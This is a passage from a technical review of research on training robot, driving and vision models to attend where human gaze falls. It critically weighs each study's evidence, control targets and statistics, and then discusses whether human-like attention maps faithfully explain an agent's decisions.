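| | Standard trials | Altered trials | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without gaze | 55.8% | 40.3% | 15.5 points |
| With gaze | 66.8% | 50.3% | 16.5 points |

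Gaze added 11 points in standard trials and 10 in altered ones, so it did not reduce the loss. The loss shrank in eight tasks, grew in eight and stayed the same in two. As a share of performance in the standard trials, it fell from 28% to 25%, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

In GazeAct's main experiment, the gaze-trained robot succeeded more often after the scene changed, so it is still the better choice for a cluttered kitchen. But its advantage was about the same before the change. The experiment therefore shows that gaze improves performance, but provides almost no evidence that gaze makes a policy less sensitive to change.

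### Predicted gaze in simulation

In a study published in March 2026, Pani and Yang had no gaze recordings from their demonstrations, so they predicted gaze with a network trained on first-person videos of people doing tasks. The network takes a short clip instead of a single frame, so it can pick up how an action is progressing. They then averaged the predicted heatmaps over the frames just before and after the current one, to include looks that anticipate the next movement.

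To check the predictions, the researchers recorded where people looked while watching videos of the simulated robot. The viewers knew the robot's task but were not controlling it. The 32 regions they looked at most and the predictor's top 32 had about 26 regions in common, an overlap of 68.6% of all the regions on either list.

The main tests used LIBERO, a popular collection of simulated robot tasks. In one part, LIBERO-Spatial, the robot must pick up a black bowl from one of ten places and put it on a plate. The table gives average success over three training runs, measured after 30,000 steps.

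| Tasks | Without gaze | With gaze |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 85.9% | 95.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | 91.7% | 97.3% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 84.3% | 92.6% |
| LIBERO-10 | 66.1% | 77.9% |

About half of the improvement in LIBERO-Spatial came from one bowl location, next to the plate, where success rose from 50% to 100%. Success rose at four locations, stayed the same at four and fell at two. One of those two was the cabinet drawer, where it fell from 80% to 73.3%. Pani and Yang illustrate a failure in which the policy's attention was on the cabinet handle instead of the bowl, and they suggest that a better gaze predictor could prevent this. When they tuned the predictor on the recordings of people watching the videos, success in the drawer task rose to 78.3%, but the average over all ten locations fell slightly to 94.8%.

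Pani and Yang also report gains of 8 to 12 points in three tasks on a real robot, without giving the number of trials. Yet they list testing on a physical robot as future work.

### Two baselines for the same bowl

Pani and colleagues also tested on LIBERO-Spatial, where gaze raised the success rate from 57.9% to 69.6%. Their policy without gaze scored 28 points lower than Pani and Yang's, even though both groups trained for 30,000 steps and Pani and colleagues used the newer model, π0.5.

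The likely reason is the number of cameras. Pani and colleagues say their simulated test used a single view, whereas Pani and Yang normally gave their policy several. When Pani and Yang blanked one camera's image, their policy without gaze dropped from 85.9% to 56.3%, close to the 57.9% that Pani and colleagues report. The results are also close at each of the ten locations, where Pani and colleagues' scores are 1.3 to 2 points higher. This similarity is surprising for policies trained in different ways, and neither group comments on it.

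*LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a study of how robot policies cope with poor visual information, also found that losing a camera greatly reduces success. When one of two views was unavailable, the success rate fell from 92.5% to 28.2% for π0 and from 97.2% to 22.7% for π0.5.

However, both baselines are low for these models. *Beyond Which* (2026) lists published LIBERO-Spatial scores of 96.8% for π0 and 98.8% for π0.5. Pani and Yang's gaze-trained π0 scored 95.5%, slightly below the published score for π0 without gaze. Similarly, gaze raised OpenVLA's score from 76.0% to 82.2% in their tests, which is still below its published score of 84.7%.

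Pani and Yang may have stopped training too early to tell whether gaze raises the level a policy can eventually reach. Their policy without gaze was still improving fast, from 62.6% at 20,000 steps to 85.9% at 30,000, and might have caught up with more training. In that case, gaze would have made learning faster, which is useful when training is expensive, but would not have made the final policy better. The same could be true of the real-robot tasks. In one, the policy without gaze placed a cube on a plate 4% of the time after 20,000 steps and 32% after 40,000, when training stopped.

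### Lighting, noise and a missing camera

Pani and Yang tested robustness by changing the lighting, adding noise to the camera images, rewording the instructions (for example, using "grab" instead of "pick") and blanking out a camera. They emphasise that the gaze-trained policy scored higher under all these conditions. The table shows how many percentage points each policy lost. The figures for lighting and noise are averages over the three parts of LIBERO on which they ran the test, and the other two rows are for LIBERO-Spatial.

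| Change | Loss without gaze | Loss with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Camera noise | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Reworded instructions | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| One camera missing | 29.6 | 31.2 |

Gaze reduced the loss by two points for lighting and by about one point for noise and reworded instructions. This is some evidence of robustness, but the differences are small, and Pani and Yang don't report how much the results varied between training runs. The conclusion also depends on whether the loss is measured in points or relative to the original failure rate. In LIBERO-Spatial, the change in lighting more than doubled the failure rate of the policy trained with gaze, from 4.5% to 10.9%, and raised the other policy's by about 60%, from 14.1% to 22.8%.

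The missing camera was the only severe test, and gaze did not reduce the loss in points on it. Lighting and noise lowered the ordinary policy's score so little that gaze could not have prevented much loss.

Later benchmarks are harder. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) keeps the tasks the same but changes the robot's hardware setup. Nine policies succeeded in 93% to 98% of standard trials, but average success among the eight that completed the full test fell to 51% under the most severe changes. Moving the cameras lowered success the most. Testing a gaze-trained policy under these conditions would show much more about its robustness than dimming the lights does.

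### How strong the pull should be

Pani and colleagues varied λ, the weight of the gaze penalty, on six of their real-robot tasks, and Pani and Yang varied it on all four parts of LIBERO.

| Study | No gaze | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pani and colleagues | 59.5% | 73.5% | 58.0% | 38.0% |
| Pani and Yang | 82.0% | 90.8% | 82.2% | 41.6% |

The results from the real and simulated robots agree, which is reassuring. The best penalty strength was the lowest one tried, so a weaker penalty might work better. The method gained an average of 14 points on the six real-robot tasks and about 9 on the other 12, so the real-robot tasks make it look somewhat stronger than it is.

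Pulling a policy's attention strongly toward where people look can harm it, because a robot also needs to see things that people don't look at. The tea-makers rarely looked at their own hands, which are the equivalent of a robot's gripper. *LIBERO-VPro* has evidence of how much the gripper matters. Hiding the object that π0.5 was supposed to pick up lowered its success only from 97.2% to 93.4%, but hiding the gripper or the point of contact lowered it to 47.5%. An improved version of OpenVLA dropped from 97.0% to 16.2% when it lost those cues.

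The policies probably managed without information about the object because they had memorised where it usually was, which is undesirable. But a penalty strong enough to move most of a policy's attention from the gripper to the bowl could remove information about the gripper that the policy relies on, and the information about the bowl that replaces it is often unnecessary.

Mistakes in the heatmaps also matter more under a strong penalty, because the policy has to copy them even if doing so makes its movements worse. This applies to gaze points that land one patch away from the button, blobs at the centre of the image, and look-ahead fixations.

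A strong penalty may also damage what the vision-language model had already learned, since training it to match the heatmap changes the parameters it uses to recognise objects and follow instructions. Neither group ran an experiment that would distinguish between these explanations.

Jia and colleagues use a gentler kind of supervision. They add a few attention heads to π0 and train those heads to attend to the relevant object, leaving the original ones unsupervised. The new heads have no influence on the policy at first and acquire it gradually during training. Their targets are outlines of objects instead of gaze, and the penalty depends only on the total attention inside the outline:

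L_object = −ln(attention inside the outline)

The loss is 1.61 when 20% of the attention is inside the outline and 0.22 when 80% is. The policy can attend to either the rim or the handle of a cup, whereas a gaze heatmap also specifies which part to attend to. On a version of LIBERO with altered scenes, cameras and instructions, these object heads raised π0's success rate from 68.2% to 73.4%. A similar design might allow stronger gaze supervision without the harm, but this would need testing.

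### Giving a robot a fovea

Researchers can also use gaze to change a policy's input rather than to train its attention. *Look, Focus, Act* (Chuang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot with two arms for handling objects and a third that carries a camera. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset that records gaze, and the camera moves with the operator's head.

The policy divides each image into small patches around the gaze point and larger ones further out, then shrinks them all to the same size. This produces 20 tokens, compared with 324 from a uniform grid of small patches. Self-attention exchanges information between every pair of tokens, so the number of pairs falls from about 105,000 to 400. Chuang and colleagues report 94% less computation in the part of the network that processes images, and training that was about seven times faster.

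Chuang and colleagues tried two ways to predict gaze when the robot works alone. In one, a separate network predicts a gaze point from a small copy of the image. In the other, the policy outputs the next gaze point as one more movement, along with the arm movements.

The policies were tested on six simulated tasks, such as threading a needle and pouring from a test tube, with and without small distracting objects nearby. The table shows results averaged over the six tasks for networks first trained on ordinary photographs.

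| Image patches | Without distractors | With distractors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 324, uniform | 69.5% | 45.3% | 24.2 points |
| 20, uniform | 66.3% | 36.0% | 30.3 points |
| 20, around gaze from a separate network | 73.8% | 50.5% | 23.3 points |
| 20, around gaze from the policy itself | 62.7% | 50.2% | 12.5 points |

Chuang and colleagues conclude that foveated vision makes policies more robust to distractors. But when a separate network predicts the gaze, the foveated policy's average success rate is a few points higher than that of the policy with 324 uniform patches both with and without distractors, so distractors reduce it by nearly as much. Distractors can also cause the gaze predictor to make errors. This seems to have happened when the robot poured from the test tube, where success fell from 92% to 30%.

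The policy that predicted its own gaze did lose much less. But it was the worst of the four when there were no distractors, mainly because of a task in which the robot hangs a package on a small hook. The policy had to move its gaze from the package to the hook, which was at the edge of the image where there was little detail, and it often failed to find the hook.

These scores are somewhat generous because Chuang and colleagues tested each policy at ten points during training and reported the best result. On a real robot, they tested only the finished policies, and the advantage mostly disappeared. In 50 trials per condition, the policy with foveated vision (using the separate gaze network) dropped a ball into a hoop 62% of the time without distractors and 56% with them, compared with 64% and 48% for the policy with uniform patches. The foveated policy was slightly worse at inserting a toothbrush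 into a hole, both with and without distractors.

Pani and Yang also tried foveated images, and the success rate on LIBERO-Spatial fell from 85.9% to 78.5%. They think blurring the edges removed useful context, such as the shape of the table. But their network had learned from ordinary sharp images, while Chuang and colleagues first trained theirs on foveated ones.

The strongest argument for a robot fovea is therefore that it achieves roughly the same success with a sixteenth of the tokens, which is valuable even if the robot is no more robust.

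### Following the user's eyes

*Gaze2Act* uses live gaze to resolve ambiguous instructions. If there are several similar cups on a table, "hand me the cup" doesn't identify one, so even a perfectly attentive robot could pick up the wrong cup. The user wears glasses with an eye tracker and says a keyword while looking at the cup they want. Software then outlines that cup in the robot's camera image, and adds a heatmap if it matters where the robot grasps it.

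The average success rate was 83.5% across 15 tasks on a humanoid robot, with 50 trials per task. The same underlying policy succeeded 23.2% of the time when given only a written description, and two methods that used the description to mark the object succeeded 39.6% and 41.5% of the time. The researchers made the descriptions as specific as they could, such as "the red patterned cup with white lid".

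These gains are much larger than those from gaze supervision, but they don't support the fourth premise. The training demonstrations contained no recorded gaze, because the researchers marked the targets afterwards. The user's gaze is new information about what they want, and clicking on the right cup would presumably work about as well if the user had a hand free.

The keyword also keeps most idle glances from misleading the robot, because the system uses gaze only when the user speaks. It then tracks the chosen object until the next command. Users can still be looking at the wrong thing when they speak, and the match between the two views can fail if something blocks the object or the user's head moves quickly.

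Changing the target after the robot had started moving was much harder. The robot succeeded in 14 of 30 such trials, compared with 4 and 5 for the two methods that marked objects from a description.

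## Whether human gaze itself produces the gain

Gaze supervision adds a term to the training loss, usually makes the agent's attention more concentrated, and shifts that attention toward things that matter for the task. Any of these changes could explain a higher success rate, and none of them requires human gaze.

If the gain comes from the extra term, almost any penalty on attention should help, because it makes the network less able to fit its training data too closely, an effect called regularisation. If the gain comes from concentration, a compact map should help even when it marks the wrong place, since a network that spreads its attention over the whole image takes in a lot of background. If gaze helps only by marking relevant objects, software that finds those objects should work as well, making eye tracking unnecessary.

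Researchers can separate these explanations with control targets, which are maps that replace the real gaze map for an image during training.

| Control target | What it keeps | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform or random map | The penalty | Any penalty helps |
| Blob at the centre of the image | The penalty and the concentration | Any concentration helps |
| Shuffled gaze, taken from a different image | The penalty, the concentration and people's usual viewing habits | Gaze helps even if it doesn't match the image |
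| Software's map of the relevant objects | Everything except the human viewer | Any map of the relevant objects helps |

Training on random maps can have nearly the same effect as training on uniform ones. Under the standard loss, the gradient on each patch's logit is S − G, so a network that can't predict the target from the image ends up with attention close to the average of all the targets. If the random map changes every time, that average is nearly uniform. With shuffled gaze, it is the average gaze map, which for most photographs is a broad blob near the middle. A network trained on shuffled gaze can therefore learn which part of the frame people usually look at, but not how their gaze depends on the image's content.

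### Random cues in visual question answering

The doubts about human supervision began in visual question answering, where a network answers a written question about a photograph. These networks often ignore the photograph. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that answers "yellow" when asked the colour of bananas, regardless of how ripe they are. The VQA-CP dataset exposes this problem because its common answers differ between training and testing. For example, the most common answer to questions about which sport a picture shows might be tennis in training and volleyball in testing.

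Selvaraju and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a method called HINT. They used maps from an earlier experiment in which people sharpened parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer a question about it. HINT ranks the regions of a photograph by how strongly they influence the network's score for the correct answer, and penalises the network when this ranking differs from people's. With maps for about 6% of the data, HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%.

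They also tried supervising the attention weights directly, which is closer to gaze supervision, and accuracy stayed at 39.4%. Their explanation is that later layers can ignore what attention supplies. When they hid regions one at a time to see which ones affected the answer, the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.10 with the attention weights and 0.48 with the measure of influence that HINT supervises.

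Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, then tested whether the human maps were responsible for HINT's gain. They trained HINT and a related method, SCR, with four kinds of cue: the human maps, irrelevant cues made by inverting those maps so that the least important regions became the most important, random cues that stayed fixed, and random cues that changed on every pass through the data. Without any cues, the network's accuracy was 40.1%. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

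| Cues | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between cues were not statistically significant. The HINT networks also got mostly the same questions right and wrong. The network trained on human cues matched each of the other HINT networks in this way on 90% to 92% of questions, and matched the network without cues on 84%.

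Shrestha and colleagues think the methods work by making the network stop favoring the answers that were common in training. Suppose "no" is the right answer to 70% of yes-or-no questions in training but only 30% in the test. A network that always answers "no" gets 30% of the test questions right, while one that answers at random gets 50%, and neither uses the picture. In VQA-CP, "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" is more common in the test. HINT with human cues raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, and random cues raised it slightly more.

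Other results fit this explanation. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. On a version of the dataset where the common answers stay the same, so that forgetting them doesn't help, accuracy fell from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 61.5%. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain on that version, but they had also kept training on the questions without maps. Shrestha and colleagues then built a penalty that uses no maps and pushes the network to give every answer a score of zero, right or wrong. With this penalty applied to 1% of the training data, the network reached 48.9% on VQA-CP.

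Human cues compare slightly better when the results are split by type of question than they do in the overall averages. On questions whose answer is neither yes, no nor a number, SCR scored 48.0% with human cues, 46.4% with irrelevant ones and 45.1% with random ones, compared with 47.2% for the network without cues. Random cues offset their lower score here by doing better on yes-or-no questions. Human cues may therefore have helped slightly on the questions that most required looking at the image, while forgetting produced nearly all of the reported gain.

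### Better losses and better data

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) accepted in *VisFIS* that earlier methods had learned little from the human maps, but attributed this to the methods. They kept a penalty for disagreeing with people about which regions matter and added three requirements. The network should answer correctly when given only the important regions, be uncertain when given only the unimportant ones, and give the unimportant ones no weight when given all regions. This raised accuracy both when the distribution of answers matched the training data and when it differed, by up to 4.7 percentage points on one dataset. Random maps did not produce the improvement. They dropped direct supervision of attention weights because early experiments were unpromising.

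Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, blame the data instead. These networks receive a list of objects that a detector has found in the photograph, rather than the photograph, and the detector makes mistakes. If it has labelled a cow as a horse, a penalty that directs the network to the "horse" teaches it to answer "cow" for the wrong reason. In Reich and Schultz's data, the list contained everything needed for an answer for only about 30% of training questions. The usual way of matching human maps to objects, by overlap in position, also marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 had the right content.

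Reich and Schultz corrected the lists used for training, then tested the networks on questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. The table shows accuracy when the common answers had also changed.

| Training data | No supervision | Attention supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| Corrected objects, matched by position | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| Corrected objects, matched by position and content | 62.5% | 66.2% |

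Supervising attention weights had failed for Selvaraju and for Ying, but it worked once the input contained the relevant information. The last two rows also serve as a control, because the networks saw the same corrected objects and only the accuracy of the cues differed. The gain more than doubled when the cues were more accurate, which regularisation alone would not explain.

None of this shows that the cues have to come from people. In their main experiment, Reich and Schultz took the relevant objects from the dataset's scene descriptions. Ying and colleagues gained up to 4.7 points on a dataset whose annotations are generated along with its questions.

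The history matters for agents because moving a driving agent to a new town is much like changing the common answers. An agent that has learned to use the sidewalk to decide when to turn might do better in the new town if anything disrupted that habit, even a penalty that pushed its attention toward random places.

### Other targets for the robot

Pani and colleagues compared real gaze with three other targets on six of their real-robot tasks, with 100 trials per task and method. The first target gave every patch the same value, the second put most of the value near the middle of the image, and the third was gaze predicted by a published estimator designed for first-person video.

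| Task | No penalty | Uniform | Central | Predicted gaze | Real gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on plate | 39% | 36% | 43% | 58% | 64% |
| Cup in container | 66% | 57% | 59% | 69% | 73% |
| Towel in basket | 78% | 62% | 73% | 80% | 90% |
| Cube on plate | 73% | 57% | 63% | 77% | 82% |
| Syringe on tray | 46% | 38% | 44% | 56% | 61% |
| Open rice cooker | 55% | 47% | 51% | 63% | 71% |
| Average | 59.5% | 49.5% | 55.5% | 67.2% | 73.5% |

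These results are strong evidence against the idea that any penalty helps. The uniform target lowered success on all six tasks, by an average of 10 points. It isn't a neutral penalty, though, because it discourages the robot from concentrating its attention, and finding a button requires some concentration. The central target lowered average success by 4 points, which could be chance, while real gaze raised it by 14, so concentrating attention in a fixed place is not enough to produce the gain.

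Predicted gaze raised success by 7.7 points, more than half of the gain from real gaze. Real gaze did better on every task, by 4 to 10 points. If the two kinds of policy were equally good, a difference as large as the average across tasks would arise by chance less than 2% of the time with 600 trials per method. This calculation accounts for chance variation in the trials but not in training.

The estimator may also have been less accurate because images from the robot's overhead and wrist cameras don't look much like what a person sees from head height. A better estimator might close some of the 6-point gap. Pani and colleagues report varying the strength of the penalty only for real gaze, so the other targets might also have done better at a different strength.

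The experiment lacks two controls. Shuffled gaze would show how much of the gain comes from the parts of the image where operators usually look, which may not be the centre. A mask of the objects named in the instruction would show whether gaze adds anything to knowing which objects matter. Without that mask, the experiment shows that a target has to fit the scene, and that gaze recorded on the task fits it better than one estimator's prediction.

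### Other targets for the driving agent

Zhuang and colleagues tested control targets only in their four scenes with hidden pedestrians and vehicles. One agent learned from random masks. Another learned from class activation maps, which need no human data and highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's output. The human attention in this comparison comes from the network that predicts where drivers look. The table shows each method's success rate and spread over five models.

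| Scene | Human attention | Class activation maps | Random masks | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian visible, then hidden | 0.66 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.04 | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.21 ± 0.05 |
| Pedestrian hidden throughout | 0.72 ± 0.14 | 0.63 ± 0.15 | 0.43 ± 0.40 | 0.59 ± 0.26 |
| Junction where the agent should slow down | 0.84 ± 0.07 | 0.83 ± 0.16 | 0.72 ± 0.20 | 0.75 ± 0.06 |
| Traffic visible through gaps | 0.79 ± 0.11 | 0.77 ± 0.10 | 0.65 ± 0.27 | 0.70 ± 0.06 |

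Random masks gave no sign of a benefit, averaging 51% over the four scenes compared with 56% for no guidance. Human attention beat random masks in all four scenes, but the random results varied so much that the difference is clear only in the first. If the spreads are standard deviations over the five models, Welch's *t*-test gives a *p*-value of about 0.003 for that scene and between 0.19 and 0.33 for the other three.

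The comparison with class activation maps is much less favourable to gaze. Human attention was ahead by 3, 9, 1 and 2 points, and no *p*-value is below about 0.35. These results don't prove that the two targets are equally good, since the figures for the first scene are compatible with anything from a 13-point disadvantage for human attention to a 19-point advantage. But in that scene, where guidance made by far the most difference, machine-made maps produced a gain of 42 points, compared with 45 for human attention.

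The agent trained on class activation maps achieved this with less human-like attention. In all four scenes, the KL divergence between its attention and predicted human gaze was higher than for the agent trained on human attention, at 2.11 against 1.86 in the first scene and 4.92 against 3.67 in the last. Zhuang and colleagues argue that the human-trained agent's attention still looks more reasonable, and they note that using class activation maps roughly doubled the training time. These practical advantages don't depend on gaze producing better driving.

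The tests in new towns, the study's best evidence of robustness, included no control target. An agent trained on random masks or class activation maps might also have stopped using the sidewalk. This is unlikely for random masks, which did poorly with hidden pedestrians, but it remains a serious possibility for class activation maps.

### A transformer tuned on shuffled fixations

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, April 2026) includes the shuffled control that both of these studies lack. Knights started with Google's ViT-B/16, a vision transformer already trained to classify photographs, and trained one copy on people's attention maps for 10,000 photographs. Knights trained a second copy on the same maps, but paired each with the wrong photograph. A third copy was left unchanged.

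Training changed only the parameters of self-attention, about a third of the total. The loss was

L = L_distill + λ L_KL

with λ set to 1. L_KL is the KL divergence between the network's attention map and the human map. L_distill penalises any change in the vector that summarises the image for the classifier. To get a single attention map from 12 layers with 12 heads each, Knights averaged the heads in each layer, added a term for the information that bypasses self-attention, and multiplied the layers' matrices together. The result estimates how much each patch contributes to the summary vector after all the layers.

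On 5,000 new photographs, the network trained on correctly paired maps matched people better than the other two on all five measures of similarity. It did better than the original network on every photograph. The gain was largest on the photographs where people disagreed most about where to look, perhaps because the original network already did fairly well on the others.

Knights also checked for three human habits: looking more at people and animals than at inanimate things, looking more at small objects than at large ones, and concentrating on few places. The table's first two rows show the difference in attention per unit of area. The last row shows entropy in bits, which is lower when attention is more concentrated.

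| Habit | People | Original | Shuffled maps | Correct maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for people and animals | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Preference for small objects | 0.030 | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 |
| Entropy | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

The network trained on correct maps became more like people on all three measures, and its preference between small and large objects reversed. But training closed only about a tenth of the gap in entropy and a seventh of the gap in the preference for people and animals. Shuffled maps also produced a fair part of each change, including about half of the small shift toward people and animals, so some of the apparent learning from fixations doesn't depend on matching them to the right images.

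Knights argues that the reversal shows a real change in how the network represents images, because the loss had no term for object size. But the human maps contain the preference for small objects, so a network that copies them well enough will acquire it anyway.

Accuracy did not change. Knights tested the tuned and original networks on ordinary photographs, photographs with 15 kinds of corruption such as fog and noise, and photographs of objects in unfamiliar positions and settings. The Bayes factors in favour of equal accuracy were 222, 243 and 89. A factor of 222 means the results are 222 times as likely under equal accuracy as under a difference in accuracy.

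This is a good result for Knights, since attention became more human-like without hurting performance. But it does not support the fourth premise, because more human-like attention brought no benefit on corrupted or unfamiliar images, where the argument for gaze supervision implies it should. The test was unlikely to show a benefit, however, because Knights left the classifier unchanged and penalised any change in the vector it receives, which trained the network to keep classifying images as before.

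The maps also came from free viewing, in which people looked at the photographs without a task. The viewers indicated where they were looking with a mouse instead of an eye tracker. Such maps reflect salience and the viewers' own interests, so they might not help a network that has to turn left across a street, or even one that has to name the main object in a picture.

Knights then repeated the procedure with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Its attention also became less human-like, with the correlation falling from 0.39 to 0.11. Because the procedure failed to make the network's attention more human-like, the drop in accuracy isn't evidence that human-like attention harms a convolutional network. Knights suggests that a transformer's attention can change separately from its knowledge of what things look like, whereas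 in a convolutional network the two are mixed together. That may explain why a convolutional network is hard to adjust after training, but such networks can still benefit from gaze. The Atari agents trained with GABRIL were convolutional and did benefit, and they learned the task and the gaze maps together.

### Maps from a vision-language model

If gaze helps by marking relevant objects, a model with broad knowledge of scenes might mark them without a human viewer. In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on the simulated driving recordings that Banayeeanzade and colleagues had collected for GABRIL. All four of GABRIL's developers also worked on AutoFocus-IL.

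AutoFocus-IL first gives a vision-language model 25 frames from a demonstration. The model summarizes the task and its risks, and lists the objects that might appear. A separate detector finds those objects in every frame, and software tracks them. Whenever the set of visible objects changes, the vision-language model receives the frame and the driver's action, and picks the objects that matter for that action. For example, it would pick a pedestrian on the road but not one walking along the sidewalk.

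Each chosen object gets a Gaussian bump at its centre. Objects from the previous four frames stay on the map but fade and spread out, so that after four frames a bump has 24% of its original height and is 2.4 times as wide. Training then penalises the agent's convolutional network for activity outside the marked places:

L = L_BC + λ ‖(1 − g) ⊙ ψ²‖

Here L_BC measures errors in copying the driver, *g* is the map scaled from 0 to 1, ψ is the output of the last convolutional layer, and ⊙ means multiplying position by position. The loss penalizes activity fully where the map is zero and not at all at the centre of a bump.

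On the ten routes used for training, the average driving score rose from 47.8 with ordinary imitation to 62.4 with AutoFocus-IL. On ten new routes, it rose from 12.2 to 30.2. Ordinary imitation lost 74% of its score on the new routes and AutoFocus-IL lost 52%, so the maps seem to have made the agent more robust to new routes as well as raising its scores. Each average comes from only 20 drives.

Gong and colleagues also compared AutoFocus-IL with six methods that use human gaze or similar human maps, including GABRIL and AGIL. It beat the best of them by 2.2 points on the familiar routes and 1.7 on the new ones. Its standard errors were larger than these leads, at 3.9 and 2.8 points, which suggests that it did about as well as the best human-guided method. Even that result counts against the view that human gaze is essential. AutoFocus-IL also had the highest scores when icons on the screen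 showed the driver's previous action, a misleading cue like the one in the Atari experiments.

Software has some advantages over a driver's eyes. It can mark a pedestrian whom the driver noticed only from the corner of the eye, and it doesn't mark the billboard that the driver glanced at. It also has a record of what the driver did, which helps it choose objects that explain the action. But it chooses the objects for each stretch of driving from the first frame. If a pedestrian on the sidewalk steps onto the crossing and no object enters or leaves the view, the map may never mark the pedestrian.

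How the map handled time mattered more than whether a person or a machine made it. Without the fading bumps from earlier frames, AutoFocus-IL scored 49.8 on familiar routes and 16.0 on new ones, only slightly above ordinary imitation. The methods in the comparison also differ in their losses and in how they use gaze. A test of the maps alone would have used human gaze with AutoFocus-IL's loss and its treatment of time.

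The evidence from driving studies is fairly consistent that object maps can replace gaze. Class activation maps nearly matched human attention in AEGIS, and Biswas and colleagues' red-light agent drove better with artificial gaze than with real gaze. A detector can usually find cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, which are whole objects with common names.

Gaze is more likely to add something when a robot handles objects, because the robot may need to attend to a small part, such as the rim of a cup or one button on a rice cooker. Maps from a vision-language model also help with these tasks. In Gong and colleagues' trials with a real robot arm, AutoFocus-IL used such maps and succeeded 28 times out of 40, while ordinary imitation succeeded 8 times, but they had no gaze recordings for comparison. They also had to train an extra detector because the standard one couldn't find the robot's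 own gripper.

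## Whether a supervised attention map explains the agent's decisions

Even if attention maps made by software improve driving as much as human gaze does, an agent trained on gaze might attend in a way that people find easy to follow. According to the fifth premise, a passenger or an accident investigator could then look at the car's attention map and see why it braked.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its decision. If a driving agent waits and its attention map highlights an oncoming car, the map is plausible because a human driver would look there too, but it is faithful only if the agent waited because of the car.

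Similarity to human gaze measures only plausibility. Researchers calculate it from the agent's map and the gaze heatmap, without using the agent's actions. If the agent saw the same images but chose its actions at random, it would get the same score.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who knew how the model reached its decision would not need an explanation. They also advise against using human answers as the standard, since an explanation has to account for a model's mistakes too. This is a problem for human-like maps, because just before a crash an agent may be relying on something that no careful driver would look at, and a faithful map would have to highlight it.

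They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that someone will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives the judge no reason to doubt the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg also discuss text generators that learn to explain a model's decisions from explanations written by people. Such a generator learns to produce the explanation a person would give, which may not match what the model did. Gaze supervision carries a similar risk, because it trains the map to show where a person would look.

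### The case for human-like maps

Zhuang and colleagues give two reasons why AEGIS should be easier to understand. The first is that its attention resembles human attention, which they think "naturally" makes a model more interpretable. The second is that self-attention is part of the network. Methods that explain a trained network from outside are often approximate and can be slow. One such method, which hides parts of the image in turn, has to run the network 256 times to explain one small Atari frame. Attention weights are available with every decision and require no extra computation.

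Jacovi and Goldberg would not accept the second reason without evidence. They say a network with a supposedly built-in explanation should pass the same tests as any other network.

Zhuang and colleagues have evidence for the first reason. They compared each agent's attention with predicted human gaze in the new towns, with the throttle fixed so that all the agents had comparable views. They also divided the image into a 4 × 4 grid and calculated spatial entropy, which is lower when attention is more concentrated.

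| Measure | Scenario | With gaze | Cloned human policy | Without gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Car following | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Correlation | Left turn | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| KL divergence | Car following | 2.15 | 2.34 | 2.47 |
| KL divergence | Left turn | 4.26 | 4.42 | 4.50 |
| Histogram similarity | Car following | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Histogram similarity | Left turn | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
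| Spatial entropy | Car following | 0.869 | 0.928 | 0.954 |
| Spatial entropy | Left turn | 0.896 | 0.945 | 0.965 |

The gaze-trained agent's attention was closest to predicted human gaze in car following. In left turns, the cloned policy's attention was almost as close as the gaze-trained agent's and tied with it on histogram similarity, but the cloned policy completed only about a third as many left turns in the new town. Someone judging the two agents by how human their attention looked would have had little reason to expect that difference.

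The entropy results are harder to interpret. Predicted human gaze had an entropy of 0.923 in car following, and the cloned policy was closer to this value than the gaze-trained agent. Zhuang and colleagues prefer the agent's lower entropy because they think it has learned to filter out irrelevant objects. That may be good for driving, but it is a different standard from resembling human gaze. They also note that entropy doesn't depend on what the agent attends to, so an agent that attended only to a billboard would score well.

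Their models with more human-like attention also tended to earn more reward, though the link was statistically significant only in left turns. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of why even a strong link would not make the map an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would learn to distrust answers with odd-looking highlights, but the highlighted words would have played no part in producing the model's answer. Similarly, a human-like map could be a useful sign that an agent drives well without showing why it braked.

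### What 80 people ranked

Zhuang and colleagues also showed 80 people three videos, one for each kind of agent, with the agent's attention and actions visible. The participants ranked the videos by how easily the relationship between attention and action let them understand each one, how well the attention and actions met their expectations, and how confident they felt about the agent's safety and reliability. The gaze-trained agent got better average rankings than the other two.

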